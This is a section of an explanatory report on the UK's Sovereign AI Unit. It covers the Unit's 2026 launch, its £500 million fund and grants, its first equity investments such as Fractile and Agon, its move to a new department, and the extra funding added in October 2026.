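### The launch of April 2026

The government scheduled the Unit's next phase for April, but some politicians thought the launch had already happened. On 10 March an MP said the government had launched the Unit "yesterday", according to Westminster Brief. Nine days later Narayan (2026) told Parliament about "a new government VC fund" with £500 million, omitting the qualifier "up to". Kendall held the main launch on 16 April at the London headquarters of Wayve, a British self-driving car company. In remarks released beforehand, she called the fund "one of the single most important things this government will do" (Computer Weekly, *UK government's £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research*, 2026).

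Much of the press treated the fund as new. TelecomTV's *UK government unveils £500m sovereign AI fund* (2026) reported that the money would create "a new sovereign AI unit", although DSIT had set one up the year before. UKTN had not mentioned the Unit in June 2025, and its *UK's sovereign AI fund is needed to avoid Trump-era mayhem* (2026) reported that the government had "this week unveiled the fund". Computer Weekly traced the fund back only to November 2025 and did not mention that the Chancellor had set aside the money ten months before the launch. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) did connect the fund with Clifford's plan.

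The reporters were partly right, because the money only became available with the new financial year in April, and the Unit had taken a form that the Treasury never described. DSIT compared it to "a venture capital fund with the muscle of the state behind it" in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Kendall promised in a speech published by the UK government that an investment committee would choose the companies without political interference.

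The Unit, which now calls itself Sovereign AI, hired investors to run it. Joséphine Kant, the head of ventures, came from Google, Dogwood Ventures and the start-up programme Y Combinator, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. In May, Sovereign AI (2026) announced that Suzanne Ashman, formerly a general partner at the venture firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, would lead the fund as managing partner. She beat more than 60 candidates in a three-month process in which ministers took no part, according to Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026).

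To answer the charge that a government fund would be slow, Wise described a recent deal to guests at the launch. The team met the founders on a Monday, checked the company on Tuesday and decided on Wednesday, he said, as quoted in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"* (2026). Founders will like that speed, but one day is a short time to examine a company before buying part of it with public money.

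It is also unclear how important profit is to the fund. Wise wrote in February that the taxpayer "should be rewarded for taking a risk". In May, Narayan told Parliament that the fund's objectives were to grow important AI companies and anchor them in Britain, attract private capital, and strengthen the wider industry. He did not list profit, although he promised the usual controls on public money.

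### What a company can get

DSIT said in *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* that typical investments are around £1 million to £10 million. Sovereign AI gives the same range on its website and promises "market terms", but the description it supplies to search engines has an upper limit of £20 million.

A start-up can also apply for up to a million free GPU hours on the public supercomputers. GPUs are the chips most developers use to train AI, and a million hours would keep about 114 of them running continuously for a year. That is a lot for a small company, but in June 2025 Nscale alone had promised to install 10,000 chips in Britain.

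The first six firms to get supercomputer time were Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey, and the Unit was talking to about 30 more. Prima Mente uses models of biological data to study brain diseases, and Cosine builds coding agents for defence and other customers that cannot use foreign AI.

In return, several of the six gave the Unit a right of first refusal on future investments. This partly supplies the terms that Clifford's proposal lacked. The right is less valuable than shares because the Unit still has to pay for any stake and must have money left when the company next raises funds.

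Companies must also comply with "applicable UK law". In a Lords debate on 1 June, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a member complained that the Unit's representatives would not say whether firms that copy British creative work overseas without a licence could still qualify.

Any company the Unit invests in gets visa decisions within one working day, and its first ten visas for research staff are free. Officials also help companies find government customers, get access to data, have their products independently tested and deal with regulators.

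The last part of the offer is grants for "strategic assets", which for now means data sets and automated laboratories that other AI companies can use. Sovereign AI's guidance for applicants (2026) allows awards of £1 million to £9 million, but the first round had only £9 million, so a single project could have used all of it. The Unit may pay the full cost if the creator shares the asset openly and makes no commercial use of it. Commercial projects usually get up to half the cost. A larger programme, worth up to £160 million over four years, still needed approval.

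### How many stakes the money can buy

In February, two months before the grants opened, Wise had written, "We are … not a grant-making institution." If the £500 million also covers the grants, they leave less money for buying shares. Sovereign AI calls the £500 million the "fund size", which for a venture fund would normally mean money for investments. But Narayan told Parliament that "around £500 million" combined equity with public computing power, research funding and other support. The guidance for applicants likewise places the grants within the fund's "wider offer".

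The grants therefore very probably come out of the £500 million, although the government does not seem to have published a breakdown. DSIT counted the first grants round as part of its £282 million offer for research and development. If the larger programme is also part of that offer, £122 million is left for other support, such as research contracts.

The number of stakes depends on how much is left and how large each stake is:

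| Money left for shares | Stakes of £1m | Stakes of £5m | Stakes of £10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £340m, after £160m of grants only | 340 | 68 | 34 |
| £218m, after the whole £282m | 218 | 43 | 21 |

The second row is more likely to be right, though the true numbers are probably lower. Companies that do well raise money again, and an early investor has to buy more shares each time to keep the same percentage of the company. Most venture funds hold back part of their money for this. The Unit also has running costs, and some of the computing time may count against its budget. It can probably afford to invest in a few dozen companies at most, unless it makes very small investments.

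### The first investments

The Unit's first equity investment was in Callosum, a London company whose software lets different kinds of chips work together as one system. The second appears to have been in Ineffable Intelligence, which is building algorithms meant to discover new knowledge rather than copy what people already know. Isomorphic Labs followed on 12 May.

The government had backed 11 firms by 3 August, five with equity and six with computing time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). The fifth equity investment was in OLIX, which designs chips for running trained AI models. Two more companies followed in November, so the Unit had made at least seven equity investments in about seven months. If none of these seven exceeded £10 million, together they cost no more than £70 million.

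The first November investment was in Fractile, another chip designer, which raised more than £500 million. The round valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). At that price, £10 million buys less than 0.2% of Fractile. The other investors included CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

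The same sum would have bought about 3% of Agon, a defence company that is building a "virtual battlefield" for testing military AI. Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, including money from the Unit and the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). The Unit considers the size of its stakes commercially sensitive and does not disclose it, so these percentages are only illustrations.

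These deals settle two questions the Treasury left open in June 2025. One was what "working with" the British Business Bank meant. The bank has invested alongside the Unit in Ineffable Intelligence and Fractile. The other was what makes a company British. The Cabinet Office explained that every firm the Unit supports has its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large part of its workforce in Britain. Any one of these is enough, and the list does not include ownership. Odyssey qualified despite its operations in California, and so did Isomorphic, which Alphabet set up in 2021.

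Clifford had argued that private investors alone would not back new challengers to the leading AI companies. Fractile raised more than the Unit's original budget in one round, and OLIX had raised $220 million before the Unit invested. Both companies design chips, which is a different business from training frontier models, but they could evidently find plenty of private money. It is hard to tell what the Unit's investment changed for them. Government backing may still impress customers and other investors. Agon's chief executive, Tristam Constant, called it "a strong endorsement".

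### Who runs the Unit now

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and the business department became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The document did not mention the Sovereign AI Unit. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and asked for reassurance that the Unit would keep its momentum. The minister Ruth Anderson replied that the Unit would move to DBIST, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

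A letter from three ministers in September supported the same conclusion. Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that it gave DBIST responsibility for AI growth, investment and infrastructure. The Cabinet Office nonetheless publishes the Unit's news and announced the Agon investment without DBIST, probably because Narayan, now the AI minister, works in both the business department and the Prime Minister's office.

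DBIST therefore appears to run the Unit, while the centre of government sets the strategy the Unit is supposed to serve. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) worries that Burnham may have spread AI policy so thinly that nobody can grasp it. The Unit still announced the OLIX deal less than two weeks after DSIT's abolition, though it had presumably started work on it earlier.

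### The money added in October 2026

On 24 October 2026, John Healey, the new Chancellor, promised the Unit an additional £60 million to invest directly in British AI companies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). He confirmed the increase in the Budget four days later (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). The Unit would also start investing in robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing.

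The extra £60 million would pay for six more stakes of £10 million. It raises the total from £500 million to £560 million, but the full increase may be larger. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports a further £60 million for the Unit's R&D Procurement Scheme. Together these make £120 million, but the Cabinet Office wrote in November that the Chancellor had announced £140 million for the fund. The government has not explained the difference. The £18 million that Healey promised for a chip design academy would cover most of it, but Ingham lists the academy separately.

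### Small sums and repeated announcements

Healey's £60 million was new money. Between June 2025 and the October package, ministers had mostly reannounced the same £500 million, sometimes with a new chair or a new description, so someone following the headlines could easily have counted it twice. The UK government still called the fund "new" in a 2026 plan for the digital sector. Announcements of individual investments add to the confusion because they give the size of the whole funding round but not the government's share. Fractile's round, for example, was about as large as the Unit's original budget.

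The sum is also small by industry standards. In July the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon told the Lords that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year, and that British public spending would be roughly 0.3% of that. The Unit's average of £125 million a year is 0.025% of it. Dixon asked whether the government would now concentrate on areas where Britain had an advantage, and Anderson answered that technology would drive growth.

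Another minister had given a better answer in the Lords debate of 1 June, saying that the fund had chosen areas in which Britain could "realistically develop a comparative advantage". Narayan likewise said that the aim was more resilience, choice and influence, not total self-sufficiency. Policy Connect still questioned whether British infrastructure would keep pace with progress elsewhere, and saw the fast visas as an early sign of how the government's ambitions might work in practice.

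The government's main reply is that cash is only part of the offer. Sovereign AI tells founders that "any serious VC can write a cheque" and promises them "the unique powers of the British State". This argument is reasonable for a small company such as Cosine, which wants to sell to the armed forces and needs supercomputers in Britain to train its models. It is weaker for a company that has just raised £500 million and can buy its own computing power. For chip designers like Fractile and OLIX, a government order might be worth more than a £10 million investment. In November 2025, DSIT promised up to £100 million of advance purchases of AI chips, but it listed them separately from the Unit.
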